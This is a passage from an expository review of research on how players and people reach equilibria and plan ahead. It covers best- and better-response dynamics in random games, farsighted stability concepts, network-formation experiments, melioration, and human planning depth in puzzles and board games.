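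With ten players, the other eight can choose their strategies in 256 ways, and each way gives a separate square for the same two players. The probability that improving moves don't go in a circle around any of these squares is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 700 trillion. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) proves that the share of acyclic games shrinks even faster than this calculation suggests. Games with a potential are at least as rare, since they are all acyclic.

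But in most large games with a pure equilibrium, best responses can lead out of every cycle. Johnston and colleagues call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and best responses can lead from every other state to every pure equilibrium. This is stronger than weak acyclicity, which only requires a path from each state to at least one pure equilibrium. Among generic games with a pure equilibrium and a fixed number of strategies per player, the share that are not connected shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

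Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, study games with a fixed number of players as each player's number of strategies grows. Among games with an equilibrium, the share that are not connected approaches 100% for two players, about 1.3% for three and 0.002% for four.

The difference comes from how many paths lead to an equilibrium. A row is a set of states that one player can choose among while the others keep their strategies fixed. Every equilibrium lies in one row for each player, and from any other state in that row, the player would move directly to the equilibrium. Another player's best response leads to one of those other states only if that state is the best choice in her own row, which has probability 1/k if she has k strategies. Each row has k − 1 such states and there are n − 1 other players, so tracing best responses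 backward from a row leads to about n − 1 further rows on average.

If we trace the paths back in this way, the trail may die out after a few rows, and then only a few states can reach the equilibrium. The chance of this depends on the number of players:

| Players | Further rows per row, on average | Chance that the trail from one row dies out | Chance that the trails from all rows die out |
|---|---|---|---|
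| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 3 | 6% | 0.001% |

A game with at least one equilibrium has 1.6 equilibria on average, and it isn't connected if any of them is hard to reach. For three players, multiplying 1.6 by 0.8% gives the 1.3% in the theorem.

Play in a connected game may not settle under every order of moves. Heinrich and colleagues prove that if players take turns in rotation and always make best responses, the share of all games in which they settle goes to zero as games with three or more players grow. For thirty players with two strategies each, their formula puts that share at about 3.5% at most. When players move in rotation and a state recurs with the same player to move, the same moves follow, so the cycle repeats forever.

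With a random order of turns, the same players can leave the circle at a different point each time. In games that have an equilibrium and give each player two strategies, the chance that the players settle approaches 100% as the number of players grows. Simulations by Heinrich and colleagues suggest that this also holds with more strategies, as long as there are at least three players. Heinrich and colleagues also tried repeating a longer, randomly chosen sequence of turns. With longer sequences, the players settled more often but took more steps to do so.

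### Why better responses can beat best responses

Moving in a random order doesn't help two players settle. A player who has just made a best response has no reason to move again until the other does, so the two always alternate. According to Heinrich and colleagues, two players with K strategies each settle with a probability of about √(π/K) when K is large, which is about 18% for 100 strategies and 1.8% for 10,000.

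In *When "Better" is better than "Best"* (2020), Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza explain why best responses do so badly and show that random better responses do well. The states form a square table in which Anna chooses the row and Ben the column. Each new state they reach by best responses is an equilibrium with probability 1/K. They are trapped once they return to a row or column they have visited, which usually happens after a number of steps comparable to √K. Their chance of finding an equilibrium first is therefore comparable to √K × 1/K, or 1/√K.

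If Anna and Ben choose at random among all their improving moves, they can be trapped only in a set of states that no improving move leaves. Four states formed by two rows and two columns are such a trap only if the two states in each row are Ben's two favourites among all K in that row, and the two in each column are Anna's. For K = 100, each of these four conditions has probability 1/4,950. The table contains 4,950² sets of this shape, so the average number of four-state traps is below 4,950²/4,950⁴, or one in 24 million. By contrast, the formula in Karelas and colleagues gives an average of about 0.49 best-response circles with four states. Such circles are common, but players who accept a smaller improvement can almost always leave them.

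If the game has an equilibrium, a large trap is also unlikely. No state in the equilibrium's row can belong to a trap, because from there Ben could move straight to the equilibrium. Suppose a trap contains thirty states in some other row. From each of them, Anna must prefer staying in that row to moving to the equilibrium's row, since otherwise she could leave the trap. If each preference is a coin flip, the probability that she has all thirty is about one in a billion. Amiet and colleagues also rule out large traps spread thinly over many rows and columns. They conclude that in games with an equilibrium, the probability that random better responses reach one approaches 100% as K grows. Their theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

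### What no simple rule can guarantee

No simple rule works in every game, even if the players choose at random and sometimes accept losses. Hart and Mas-Colell call a rule uncoupled if a player's behaviour doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, they show that no such dynamics are guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even if the game has only one. Johnston and colleagues state that if each player knows only his own preferences and what everyone did in the last period, no rule that stays the same over time leads to a pure equilibrium in every generic game that has one.

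A player who is already making his best response can't rule out that the others are too, and that the present state is the game's only equilibrium. Under a rule that always settles, he must therefore stay where he is. So under any such rule, only players who could do better by switching ever change.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each choose a red, blue or white hat every day. Anna wants a different colour from Clara, Ben from Anna, and Clara from Ben. If the person they want to differ from wears white, they want to differ from the third person instead. Each prefers red or blue to white, unless the other two both wear white, in which case they want white too. The only pure equilibrium is for all three to wear white.

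Suppose Anna and Ben wear red and Clara wears blue. Only Ben is discontented. If he changes to blue, he matches Clara, who becomes the only discontented one. If he tries white, Anna and Clara still differ, so they are content and he is not. At every later step, exactly one person is discontented and at most one wears white, so the three never all wear white, whatever rule the discontented person follows, even if it involves chance.

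Players can overcome this problem by remembering the last two periods, as Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*. For example, a player could repeat her strategy if no one changed strategy between those periods and hers is a best response, and otherwise choose at random. The players then search blindly until they happen to play the same equilibrium twice in a row, after which they stay there. This works in every game with a pure equilibrium, but in a game with ten players, two strategies each and one equilibrium, it would take roughly a million periods.

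Johnston and colleagues argue that the impossibility result matters less than it seems, because games like the one with the hats are rare. They consider a rule under which each player, in every period, has some chance of switching to her best response and otherwise does nothing. The rule uses only the last period's play, and it reaches an equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game, since the right players always have some chance of moving in the right order. It therefore fails in at most about 1.3% of three-player games with a pure equilibrium and very many strategies. Johnston and colleagues compare the rule to the simplex method, which is slow on specially constructed problems but usually fast in practice.

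Their theorems don't cover how long the players will take, and a path through a large game may be very long. Random games may also be a poor guide to the games people play. Games with a potential make up a negligible share of large random games, yet economists use them to model traffic and competition between firms. Interests that conflict as in matching pennies are also far from random. The theorems are good evidence that most conceivable games with an equilibrium have a path to it, but much weaker evidence about any particular kind of game.

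### Moving at the same time

Players must move one at a time for a potential to guarantee that play settles. Suppose a phone call between two friends is cut off. Each wants one of them to call back and the other to wait. If both call, both find the line busy, so both decide to wait. Then, since nobody is calling, both call again. Either friend's switch would have solved the problem if the other hadn't switched too, but when both switch at once, they still can't connect.

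Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, prove that this is the normal result when two players have very many strategies and the potential is random. The players end up alternating between two states, and two equilibria lie just beside these states, as they do for the friends. With 95% probability, the players begin to alternate within about ten steps.

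For three or more players, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues have only simulations, but these give the opposite result. The more strategies the players have, the more likely they are to reach an equilibrium, even if they all move at once. Both results also appeared in simulated games without a potential, provided the players' payoffs were strongly correlated. Two players can avoid the problem if each sometimes does nothing. If each friend changes plan with probability 1/2 after each clash, there is an even chance that exactly one changes and the call goes through.

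## Players who anticipate later moves

Anna and Ben each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. It takes two hunters to catch a stag, so each gets 4 if both hunt stag, but someone who hunts stag alone gets 0. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

| | Ben: stag | Ben: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Anna: hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt hares and make only better responses, they keep hunting hares forever, because whoever switches first drops from 3 to 0. But once Anna hunts stag, Ben can raise his payoff from 3 to 4 by joining her. If she expects him to join, she can accept 0 for one step to reach 4. Anna depends on Ben to take the last step, as each advertising café depends on the other, but Ben wants to take it.

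Suppose each step takes one period and Anna's discount factor is δ. If Ben joins her with probability p, and she goes back to hares for good when he doesn't, her detour is worthwhile if

δ(3 + p) > 3.

If Ben is certain to join, δ must be above 3/4. With a δ of 0.9, he must join with a probability above 1/3.

### Judging a chain of moves by its last state

Most theories of farsighted players leave out delay and risk, and assume that players care only about where a chain of moves ends. John Harsanyi proposed this approach in 1974, and Michael Chwe formalised it twenty years later. A state y indirectly dominates a state x if there is a chain of available moves

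x = y₀, y₁, …, yₘ = y

in which whoever moves from yₖ₋₁ to yₖ strictly prefers y to yₖ₋₁. On an improving path, each player who moves must prefer the next state. Here each must prefer the last one, however bad the states in between.

The state where both hunt stag indirectly dominates the one where both hunt hares. Anna moves first because she prefers 4 to 3, and Ben follows for the same reason. The state where both hunt stag also dominates the two states where only one of them does. No state dominates it, because neither player can get more than 4.

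The definition also allows several players to move together as a coalition if they all prefer the final state. In the stag hunt, Anna and Ben could then switch together, so neither would have to hunt stag alone.

### Two definitions of farsighted stability

Anna has to know where play will end before she can judge a move, but play ends only at states that nobody wants to leave. Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, explain that an idea of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern deals with this circularity by defining all the stable states at once. A farsighted stable set is a set of states that meets two conditions:

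- No state in the set indirectly dominates another state in the set.
- Some state in the set indirectly dominates each state outside it.

In the stag hunt, the only such set contains just the state where both players hunt stag. That state must be in the set because no other state dominates it, and the other three must be outside because that state dominates them.

Chwe's *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* defines a more cautious alternative, the largest consistent set. A state x belongs to this set if, after any move from x to another state y, play could end at a state z in the set that at least one of those who made the move likes no better than x. Here z is either y or a state that indirectly dominates y. We can find the set by starting with all the states, removing those that fail this test, and repeating the test on the rest until no more fail.

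In the stag hunt, the largest consistent set excludes the two states where only one player hunts stag. If Ben is the one hunting hares, he can join Anna and get 4, and nothing deters him because nobody would then leave that state. The set includes the state where both hunt hares, because if Anna switched to stag, she might later go back to hares and end up no better off. It therefore contains both equilibria. If the two can also switch together, nothing deters them from doing so, and only the stag equilibrium remains.

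Dutta and Vohra consider Chwe's set good for identifying states that can't be stable. Being in the set is weaker evidence of stability, since a single bad continuation is enough to deter a move, even if a better one is more likely.

Anticipation has a different effect on the two cafés. In *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Suzuki and Muto (2000) find that if players act independently, both definitions give the same two stable states, one where both players cooperate and one where both defect.

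| Game | Pure equilibria | Farsighted stable set | Largest consistent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | both hunt stag; both hunt hares | both hunt stag | both hunt stag; both hunt hares |
| Two cafés | both advertise | neither advertises; both advertise | neither advertises; both advertise |

If neither café advertises, a farsighted owner sees that starting would earn 5 only until the other café followed, and then each would earn 1 instead of 3. So neither starts. If both already advertise, neither stops alone, because the other would have no reason to follow. Foresight therefore helps the cafés stay in the good state, but it helps them return there only if they can stop together.

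### The theory of moves

The political scientist Steven Brams set out another approach in his 1994 book *Theory of Moves*. Two players start in some state, and either may change strategy first. They then take turns either changing strategy or stopping. Play ends when a player stops or when it returns to the starting state, and the players' payoffs depend only on the final state. The players choose their moves by backward induction, and Brams calls the resulting final states nonmyopic equilibria.

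Suppose both hunters start with hares and Anna moves first. If nobody stopped, they would go through the following states and return to the start. We work out the choices from the bottom row up.

| State | Whose turn | Payoff from stopping | Payoff from going on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt hares | Anna | 3 | 4 | go on |
| Anna hunts stag, Ben hares | Ben | 3 | 4 | go on |
| Both hunt stag | Anna | 4 | 3 | stop |
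| Anna hunts hares, Ben stag | Ben | 0 | 3 | go on |

Anna switches, Ben follows, and Anna stops. The same calculation leads to the stag equilibrium from every other starting state, whoever moves first, so the stag equilibrium is the only nonmyopic one.

Critics object that the results depend on arbitrary rules, such as when play ends. In matching pennies, suppose both coins show heads, so Anna is winning, and Ben may move first. Four moves bring the coins back to the start, and the rules end play there, though nothing about the coins requires it. Anna makes the fourth move and wins, so Ben gains nothing by starting. If the rules allowed a fifth move, Ben would make it and win instead.

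The order of moves can matter too. Suppose only the first café advertises, so it earns 5 and the second earns 0. If the second moves first, it starts advertising, and each ends with 1. If the first moves first, it can stop advertising, and each ends with 3. The first café would rather keep its 5, but if it expects the second to start advertising, it does better by stopping at once. Predicting the outcome from this state therefore requires a further rule about who moves first.

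When one player declines to move, the game ends for both. If Anna hunts stag and Ben declines to join her, she gets 0 and can't go back to hunting hares, as she could in most real situations.

### Counting on others to do what is convenient

The main objection to indirect dominance is that it lets a player assume that others will choose whichever continuation suits her. Dutta and Vohra show this with a small example, to which we add a story. Anna earns 3 from running a café alone. She can hand it over to Ben, who will then set either generous or harsh terms, and his decision is final. After the handover, neither earns anything until he sets terms.

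| Outcome | Anna's payoff | Ben's payoff if he likes harsh terms | Ben's payoff if he likes generous terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna keeps the café | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous terms | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Harsh terms | 1 | 6 | 2 |

If Ben prefers harsh terms, Anna should keep the café. But generous terms still indirectly dominate keeping it, because Anna would get 5 rather than 3 and Ben would get 2 rather than the 0 he has before setting terms. The definition of indirect dominance doesn't require Ben to choose harsh terms, even though they would give him 6. The farsighted stable set therefore wrongly excludes the state where Anna keeps the café.

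If Ben likes generous terms, Anna should hand the café over. The largest consistent set now gives the wrong answer, because it still includes the state where she keeps the café on the grounds that Ben could set harsh terms, although he has no reason to. Anna is always hopeful under one definition and always fearful under the other, but she should work out what Ben will do.

A second fault is that different players can rely on incompatible predictions. Suppose Anna can call in Clara as an arbitrator from one state, and Ben can call her in from another. Clara will decide for one of them and doesn't mind which. The farsighted stable set excludes both starting states because Anna and Ben would each call Clara in expecting to win, but they can't both be right. If everyone expects Clara to favour Ben, Anna's starting state should be stable and only Ben's should be unstable.

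Dutta and Vohra's remedy gives all players a single shared forecast, called an expectation function. For each state, it specifies who will move next and where, or that nobody will move. The forecast doesn't depend on how play reached that state, and the players who make a forecast move must be unable to improve on it. A state is stable if the forecast is that nobody will move from it. For Anna and the café, this amounts to backward induction, but the method also works in games with no fixed order of moves and no last move.

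Dutta and Vohra prove that a farsighted stable set remains stable after this repair if all its states give the same payoffs, so the prediction for the stag hunt doesn't change. The repair does change the predictions in other games, including their models of voting and of economies without property rights, where the strong can take from the weak.

*The Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra, 2015) had already corrected another problem in Harsanyi's version by no longer letting players who leave a group decide what everyone else gets. In Harsanyi's version, if Anna and Ben left a firm they shared with Clara, they could choose her income after they had gone. This does little harm if players look only one step ahead, since Anna and Ben care about their own payoffs. But Clara's income affects what she does next, so farsighted players could set it to make her next move suit them.

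Requiring players to choose the best available move may matter less than these examples suggest. Ray and Vohra (2019), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, argue that this requirement makes no difference to any farsighted stable set with certain reasonable, easily checked properties. But Newton (2020), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, gives a counterexample to a lemma their main proof depends on. Newton also shows that the lemma holds under an extra condition on what happens to the rest of a group when some of its members leave.

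Dekel (2023), in *Essays on Network Formation and Farsighted Behavior*, also objects that under indirect dominance a player compares the final state with the present one, as if the present state would last if the player did nothing. The café that advertises alone therefore continues, because its present 5 is more than the 3 it would get by stopping. But if it continues, the other café will start advertising too and the first will end up with 1, so it should compare 3 with 1 and stop. Dekel calls such a step preemptive because the player takes it to prevent someone else's move.

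### One player who looks ahead

Groups may include both greedy and farsighted players. We can model a greedy player as moving only if the next state is better for her, and a farsighted player as moving if she prefers the state where play will end.

In the stag hunt, only one player needs to look ahead for both to end up hunting stag. If Anna is farsighted and Ben is greedy, she switches to stag, and he joins her because it immediately raises his payoff. The cafés, however, both end up advertising if even one owner is greedy. If neither advertises and the second owner is greedy, he starts advertising to get 5 instead of 3. The first owner, even if farsighted, can then do no better than advertise too.

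Larger hunts require more foresight. Suppose the stag can be caught only if all n hunters take part, and they switch to hunting it one at a time. Each of the first n − 1 to switch sees their payoff fall from 3 to 0, and only the last gains immediately. So the first n − 1 must look ahead, and the very first must foresee n moves. If nobody can look more than three moves ahead, a group of four will never start, although a group of three might.

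### Experiments in which players build networks

Economists have tested how far ahead people look by having them build small networks in which a link between two players affects the whole group's payoffs. They call greedy players myopic. Morbitzer, Buskens and colleagues (2014) list several early experiments whose results myopic models failed to predict, and suggest that people anticipate others' behaviour, but only to a limited extent.

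In *Limited farsightedness in network formation*, Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2016) recruited 288 students in Milan and divided them into 72 groups of four. Each group started without links. At every stage, a computer picked two players at random. The two could form a link if both agreed, and either could cut an existing link between them. The game ended when all four players were satisfied with the network, though after stage 25 it could also end by chance. Players earned money only from the final network, and each group played three times.

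As in a stag hunt, the first links didn't pay, so a group of myopic players would never have formed any. In each of three versions, the researchers chose payoffs that gave farsighted players a different network to aim for. Groups usually reached it and stayed there in two of the versions:

| Farsighted prediction | Groups | Ended there in the last game | Ended without links in the last game |
|---|---|---|---|
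| All four linked to one another | 36 | about 70% | under 20% |
| Three linked to one another, one left out | 18 | about 70% | under 20% |
| Four in a line | 18 | about 20% | about 50% |

Groups often left the line because the players in the middle had a short-sighted reason to cut a link. The two players at the ends earned about twice as much as the two in the middle, so a middle player could cut a link and hope that the others would form a new line with her at one end. But further moves could then take the group away from the line altogether, often back to having no links. Groups reached a line 42 times and left it 32 times, and about two thirds of the departures began with such a cut.

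Kirchsteiger and colleagues conclude that people look ahead, but not far. In the middle of the game, myopic gains could explain about 60% of the choices that changed the network. Allowing for players who looked two moves ahead explained another 15%, and a third move added about 10%. Allowing for players who looked further ahead explained hardly any more.

The three versions differed in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the short temptation. Unequal payoffs alone don't explain the line's failure, since the network that left one player out was also unequal. Players often formed a line and then left it, so the problem wasn't just disagreement over who should be at the ends. In *Myopic or Farsighted?*, an earlier version of the paper from 2011, Kirchsteiger, Vannetelbosch and colleagues strongly rejected myopia and supported farsightedness. They had not yet run the two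 versions with unequal payoffs.

In all three versions, the farsighted prediction was also stable for myopic players once they had reached it. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan (2019), in *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games*, separated the two. Their 144 participants in Vienna played in groups of three. For thirty seconds, they could form links by agreement or cut them whenever they liked, and they earned points every second. The two games differed only in the payoffs from networks with two links:

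| Network | Game I | Game II |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 30 for each linked player, 6 for the third | the same |
| Two links | 32 for the player in the middle, 17 for each of the others | 18 for the player in the middle, 24 for each of the others |
| Three links | 22 each | the same |

In Game I, a linked player who earns 30 can get 32 by also linking to the third player. But the other two then gain by linking to each other, which leaves everyone with 22. A myopic player adds the link, and a farsighted one may refuse. In Game II, adding that link immediately reduces her payoff to 18, so even a myopic player refuses. The researchers measured how often each network was still there one second later:

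| Network | Game I | Game II |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 68% | 89% |
| Two links | 45% | 52% |
| Three links | 92% | 79% |

In each game, the most durable network was the one that myopic players would keep. But in Game I, the one-link network lasted much better than a network that nobody had reason to keep, which is good evidence of foresight. Its survival rate rose from 63% in the first ten rounds to 74% in the last ten, so players probably learned what adding the extra link would lead to.

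In Game II, a player in the three-link network can raise her payoff from 22 to 24 by cutting a link. This leaves the player now in the middle with only 18, and he wants to cut a link too. If he cuts his link with the third player, the first player ends up with 30, but if he cuts his link with her, she gets 6. A farsighted player would make the first cut if she were optimistic but not if she were cautious, and the 79% fits caution better. Caution was also sensible, because when a second cut did follow, the player who had made the first one gained only 45% of the time. At those odds, her expected payoff was about 16.8, less than the 22 she gave up.

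These games required players to foresee only about two moves, so they provide little evidence about longer chains. Dekel's later experiment again used groups of four, but first tested how well each person could plan. In the test, two players take turns adding one, two or three tokens to a basket, and whoever adds the fifteenth wins. Backward induction shows that a player should bring the total to 3, 7 or 11 whenever she can. People who did better on this test made fewer myopic choices in the network game.

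In Dekel's four-player network game, a chosen player could form a link with another player without that player's consent. Players in two separate linked pairs earned 20 each, and any third link reduced everyone to 5 or less. A fourth link could then complete a ring worth 30 each, and with all six links, everyone earned 40. A player could raise her payoff from 40 to 50 by cutting a link, but the game normally ended only if all four agreed to stop. In 87% of rounds, groups ended at an outcome predicted by theories that allow preemptive moves.

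This is a better result for foresight than the one from Milan, but Dekel made foresight easier. Players could form links without anyone's consent and try out networks in a simulator before choosing. The predicted outcomes were also efficient, meaning that no other network was better for some players without being worse for others, so some groups may have aimed for a good result for everyone without working out the whole chain of moves.

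Other experiments suggest that people can do well without looking far ahead. Comola and Fafchamps (2015), in *An Experimental Study of Decentralized Link Formation with Competition*, report that players reached a stable network in 86% of games. They attribute poor choices mostly to overthinking and to a reluctance to link with people who had been disloyal earlier. Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games*, found that networks were highly efficient in both small and large groups. They could explain their data by assuming that people make myopic best responses and prefer to link to whoever already has the most links.

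## What people and animals do

People can fail to look ahead even when they have no other players to predict. Psychologists have studied this with tasks in which choosing the option with the larger immediate reward reduces the later rewards from every option. They call it melioration when a person or animal keeps choosing the larger immediate reward and neglects how that choice affects later rewards.

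### Choosing what pays more now

Neth, Sims and Gray (2006), in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, gave thirty students 800 choices between two buttons. Each press won either two cents or nothing. One button, which we can call the tempting one, always had the better chance of winning. If h is the share of the last ten presses that went to the tempting button, the chances were:

- tempting button: 1 − (2/3)h
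- steady button: 2/3 − (2/3)h

Pressing the tempting button adds 1/3 to the chance of winning on that press, but it lowers the chance by 1/15 on each of the next ten presses, for a total expected loss of 2/3 of a win. A student who always pressed the tempting button could expect to earn $5.33, and one who always pressed the steady button $10.67.

A student who switches from the tempting button to the steady one must accept worse odds at first. After a long run on the tempting button, the first press of the steady button has no chance of winning, the second has a chance of 1/15, the third 2/15, and so on. The first five presses are worse than the 1/3 the student had before, and it takes eleven presses to make up the loss. A student who looked only ten presses ahead would therefore be right not to switch.

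The students didn't know the formula. Every ten presses, two of the three groups saw a message comparing what they could expect to earn if they continued as before with what they would earn with the best strategy. The message didn't include the best strategy itself.

| Period the message covered | Average earnings | Presses of the steady button | Students who clearly favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
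| no message | $7.27 | 38% | 1 of 10 |
| next twenty presses | $7.81 | 46% | 2 of 10 |
| rest of the session | $8.18 | 55% | 3 of 10 |

The differences between the groups' averages were not statistically significant. Most students earned no more than the roughly $8 they would have made by tossing a coin before every press. Twenty of the thirty clearly favoured the tempting button overall, but few pressed it consistently. In most stretches of twenty presses, their choices were too mixed to tell from coin tosses, whereas a strict meliorator would have pressed the tempting button every time.

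*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes a 1986 experiment in which melioration was stronger. Subjects had ten minutes to press either of two keys as many times as they could, and each press earned two cents. The wait after each press was always two seconds shorter for one key than for the other, but pressing the quicker key lengthened the waits for both keys over the next ten presses. None of the seventeen subjects found the best strategy, which was to press the slower key every time. Sixteen pressed the quicker key more often than the slower one, and over 40% pressed it at least nine times out of ten. Someone who always pressed it would have earned 67% of the maximum.

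People may meliorate because they don't notice the later effect of their choices, or because they notice it but can't resist the quicker reward. The 1993 experiments mostly support the first explanation. When the tempting option shortened the wait, subjects chose it almost 80% of the time. When it raised a coin's value instead, and the screen showed that value as a number, they chose it only about 30% of the time. They also did better when their payoffs depended on their last six choices rather than their last twenty, which made the effect of each choice appear sooner.

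In the last experiment, Herrnstein and colleagues told some subjects about the later effect. Each group had twelve people.

| Hint | Choices of the quicker option in the last third | Subjects close to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| none | 86% | 0 |
| repeated choices may change the speed of payment | 73% | 1 |
| which option speeds up both, and which slows both | 40% | 3 |

Ignorance therefore explains much, but not all, of the failure. Some subjects who ignored the strongest hint said they hadn't fully believed it, or that the results of their choices seemed to contradict it. That is understandable, since the slower option still made them wait longer each time.

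The evidence for impatience is weaker. In one experiment, coins that dropped were gains in one condition and losses in another. When coins are losses, impatient subjects benefit from picking the shorter wait, because this makes later waits longer and fewer coins drop. Subjects did slightly better in the loss condition, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Rats and pigeons also meliorate. Herrnstein and colleagues report that in typical experiments the animals lose a quarter to a third of the food or other reward they could have had. In one experiment, though, pigeons' choices settled between melioration and maximisation. Where present choices don't affect later returns, a meliorator and a maximiser behave alike, so good choices there don't show that an animal or a person plans.

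### Puzzles with a backward step

People in these experiments had to discover that a detour existed, whereas in puzzles they can see the whole problem from the start. In the best-known river-crossing puzzle, three hobbits and three orcs have to cross in a boat that holds two. Orcs must never outnumber hobbits on a bank that has any hobbits. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings.

Someone has to bring the boat back each time, so it makes sense to measure progress after each return. The number of travellers on the far bank after each return is 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and the last crossing brings it to 6. The third round trip gains nothing because two hobbits cross and then a hobbit and an orc come back, so a greedy agent that judged positions by this count would stop before making that trip.

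In experiments in the 1970s, people tended to hesitate or make mistakes on the return crossing of this third trip. They may have been reluctant to send two travellers back when one could row the boat. But the crossing is also hard to work out because, of the five possible boatloads, three would leave hobbits outnumbered and one would undo the previous crossing.

In *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems*, Jeffries, Polson and colleagues compared four versions of the puzzle with different stories but the same structure. The story did not affect how many legal moves people needed, but it greatly affected how many illegal moves they tried. The researchers could account for both results with a model that combines a preference for moves that reduce the difference between the current position and the goal, a memory of earlier positions, and an imperfect check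 for illegal moves.

Solving the puzzle doesn't prove that someone planned the backward step. After the first crossing, a person who obeys the rule and never returns to an earlier position has at most two possible moves, and only one at the backward step. She can therefore take that step by remembering where she has been, without seeing how it will help.

The Tower of Hanoi also has a backward step. With three discs, the shortest solution takes seven moves, and the number of discs on the target peg after each move is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The count drops on the third move because the player has to take the smallest disc off the target peg. But if her first subgoal is to move the two smaller discs to the spare peg, so that the largest can move, she counts the discs on the spare peg instead. That count is 0, 1 and 2 after the first three moves, so the third move is progress. A player with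 good subgoals can solve the puzzle without ever seeming to move away from her current goal. An observer needs to know how a player measures progress to tell whether she has accepted a setback.

### Stopping at a large loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* by Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), 46 volunteers learned to move between six boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each box to two others, and every move won or lost a fixed amount of money, so it was clear which moves were setbacks. On each trial, the volunteers had to make between two and eight moves, with 256 possible sequences for eight moves, and earn as much as they could. On half the trials, they had to choose the whole sequence before making the first move.

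The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group. When the loss was 140, people could always avoid it by choosing another sequence that did equally well. When it was 70, the best sequence often went through the loss to reach the large gain.

People took such detours when the sequence was short and the loss came early, but missed them more often in longer sequences. Huys and colleagues explain this by pruning, in which a person imagining a sequence of moves stops at a large loss and ignores whatever lies beyond it. In their best model, which correctly predicted 91% of the volunteers' choices, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere for 40 of the 46 people. The chance of stopping after a large loss was no lower in the groups where pruning cost money. The researchers therefore regard pruning as a reflex rather than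 a strategy that people use when it helps.

People who prune still accept small losses, so they aren't greedy agents. When losing 20 on one move from a particular box let volunteers win 140 on the next, they chose the loss about 90% of the time. But they also chose it about 40% of the time when it was their last move, although the other button would have won 20. They seem to have learned that the next box was usually a good place to be, and to have gone there even with no moves left to benefit from it. A value function that ignores the number of remaining moves would produce the same mistake.

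Loss aversion could also explain why people avoid the large loss. A person might look at the whole sequence and reject it because she gives losses more weight than gains. Huys and colleagues estimated that their volunteers weighted the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain. But models that allowed for this fitted the choices better when they also included pruning. This is good but indirect evidence that loss aversion is not the whole explanation. No one can observe where a person stops thinking, so the conclusion depends on which models the researchers compared.

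Volunteers with more symptoms of depression pruned more, though all the symptoms were mild. Huys and colleagues suggest that the brain chemical serotonin may be involved, since it seems to help people and animals hold back in response to punishment. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* extends the research to depressed people but includes no measurements of brain chemistry, so it can't test that suggestion.

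### How far ahead people plan

Board games let researchers study longer plans. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers fitted a model to each person's moves. The model scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row, searches the most promising continuations, abandons poor ones, and sometimes overlooks a feature.

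Thirty people played five sessions against a computer. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, also used in chess, so they could expect to score about 63% against their earlier selves. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. They found the same two changes in 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones. The phone players also got better at judging positions, perhaps because they had started out worse at it.

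In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) relate this result to an old debate about whether experts look further ahead or mainly recognise patterns. The experiment supports the view that experts look further ahead, but it also shows that noticing what is on the board mattered at least as much.

Van Opheusden and colleagues estimate that people plan four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. They warn that people probably plan the later moves only loosely, and that their model often keeps searching after its choice is settled, which may make the estimate too high. For chess, *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites older studies in which top players averaged between 3.6 and 5.4 moves, and another in which grandmasters averaged 13.8.

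People who are new to a game seem to plan much less than experienced players. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play unfamiliar board games against each other, each game only once. The researchers compared the 9,892 moves with the predictions of two models. One looked a single move ahead and scored the result by how much it advanced the player's own line and blocked the opponent's. The other, a version of the model for experienced players, searched about five moves deep. The one-move model explained people's moves best in 37 of 41 games. It did less well in tic-tac-toe, which was familiar, and in some games where completing a line loses.

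The deeper model also scored positions in a more sophisticated way, so depth alone doesn't explain its poorer fit. Near the end of a game, models that searched deeper fit about as well as the one-move model. All the games were also related to tic-tac-toe, where it is easy to see whether a move makes progress. In a game like chess, a beginner might not know what to count as progress.

A player who looks one move ahead is greedy in that she picks the move that scores best on a rough value function, which she can work out from the rules. She usually can't judge a move by whether it wins or loses, because most moves don't end the game.

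### When a short plan is enough

Planning less can be sensible when thinking takes time and effort. In simulations by Collins and colleagues, the one-move model examined about 500 times fewer positions than the deeper one, but its estimates of which side a game favoured agreed fairly well with perfect play. Similarly, in the earlier comparison of planning depths, looking three moves ahead instead of one took far more work but only modestly reduced the largest possible loss.

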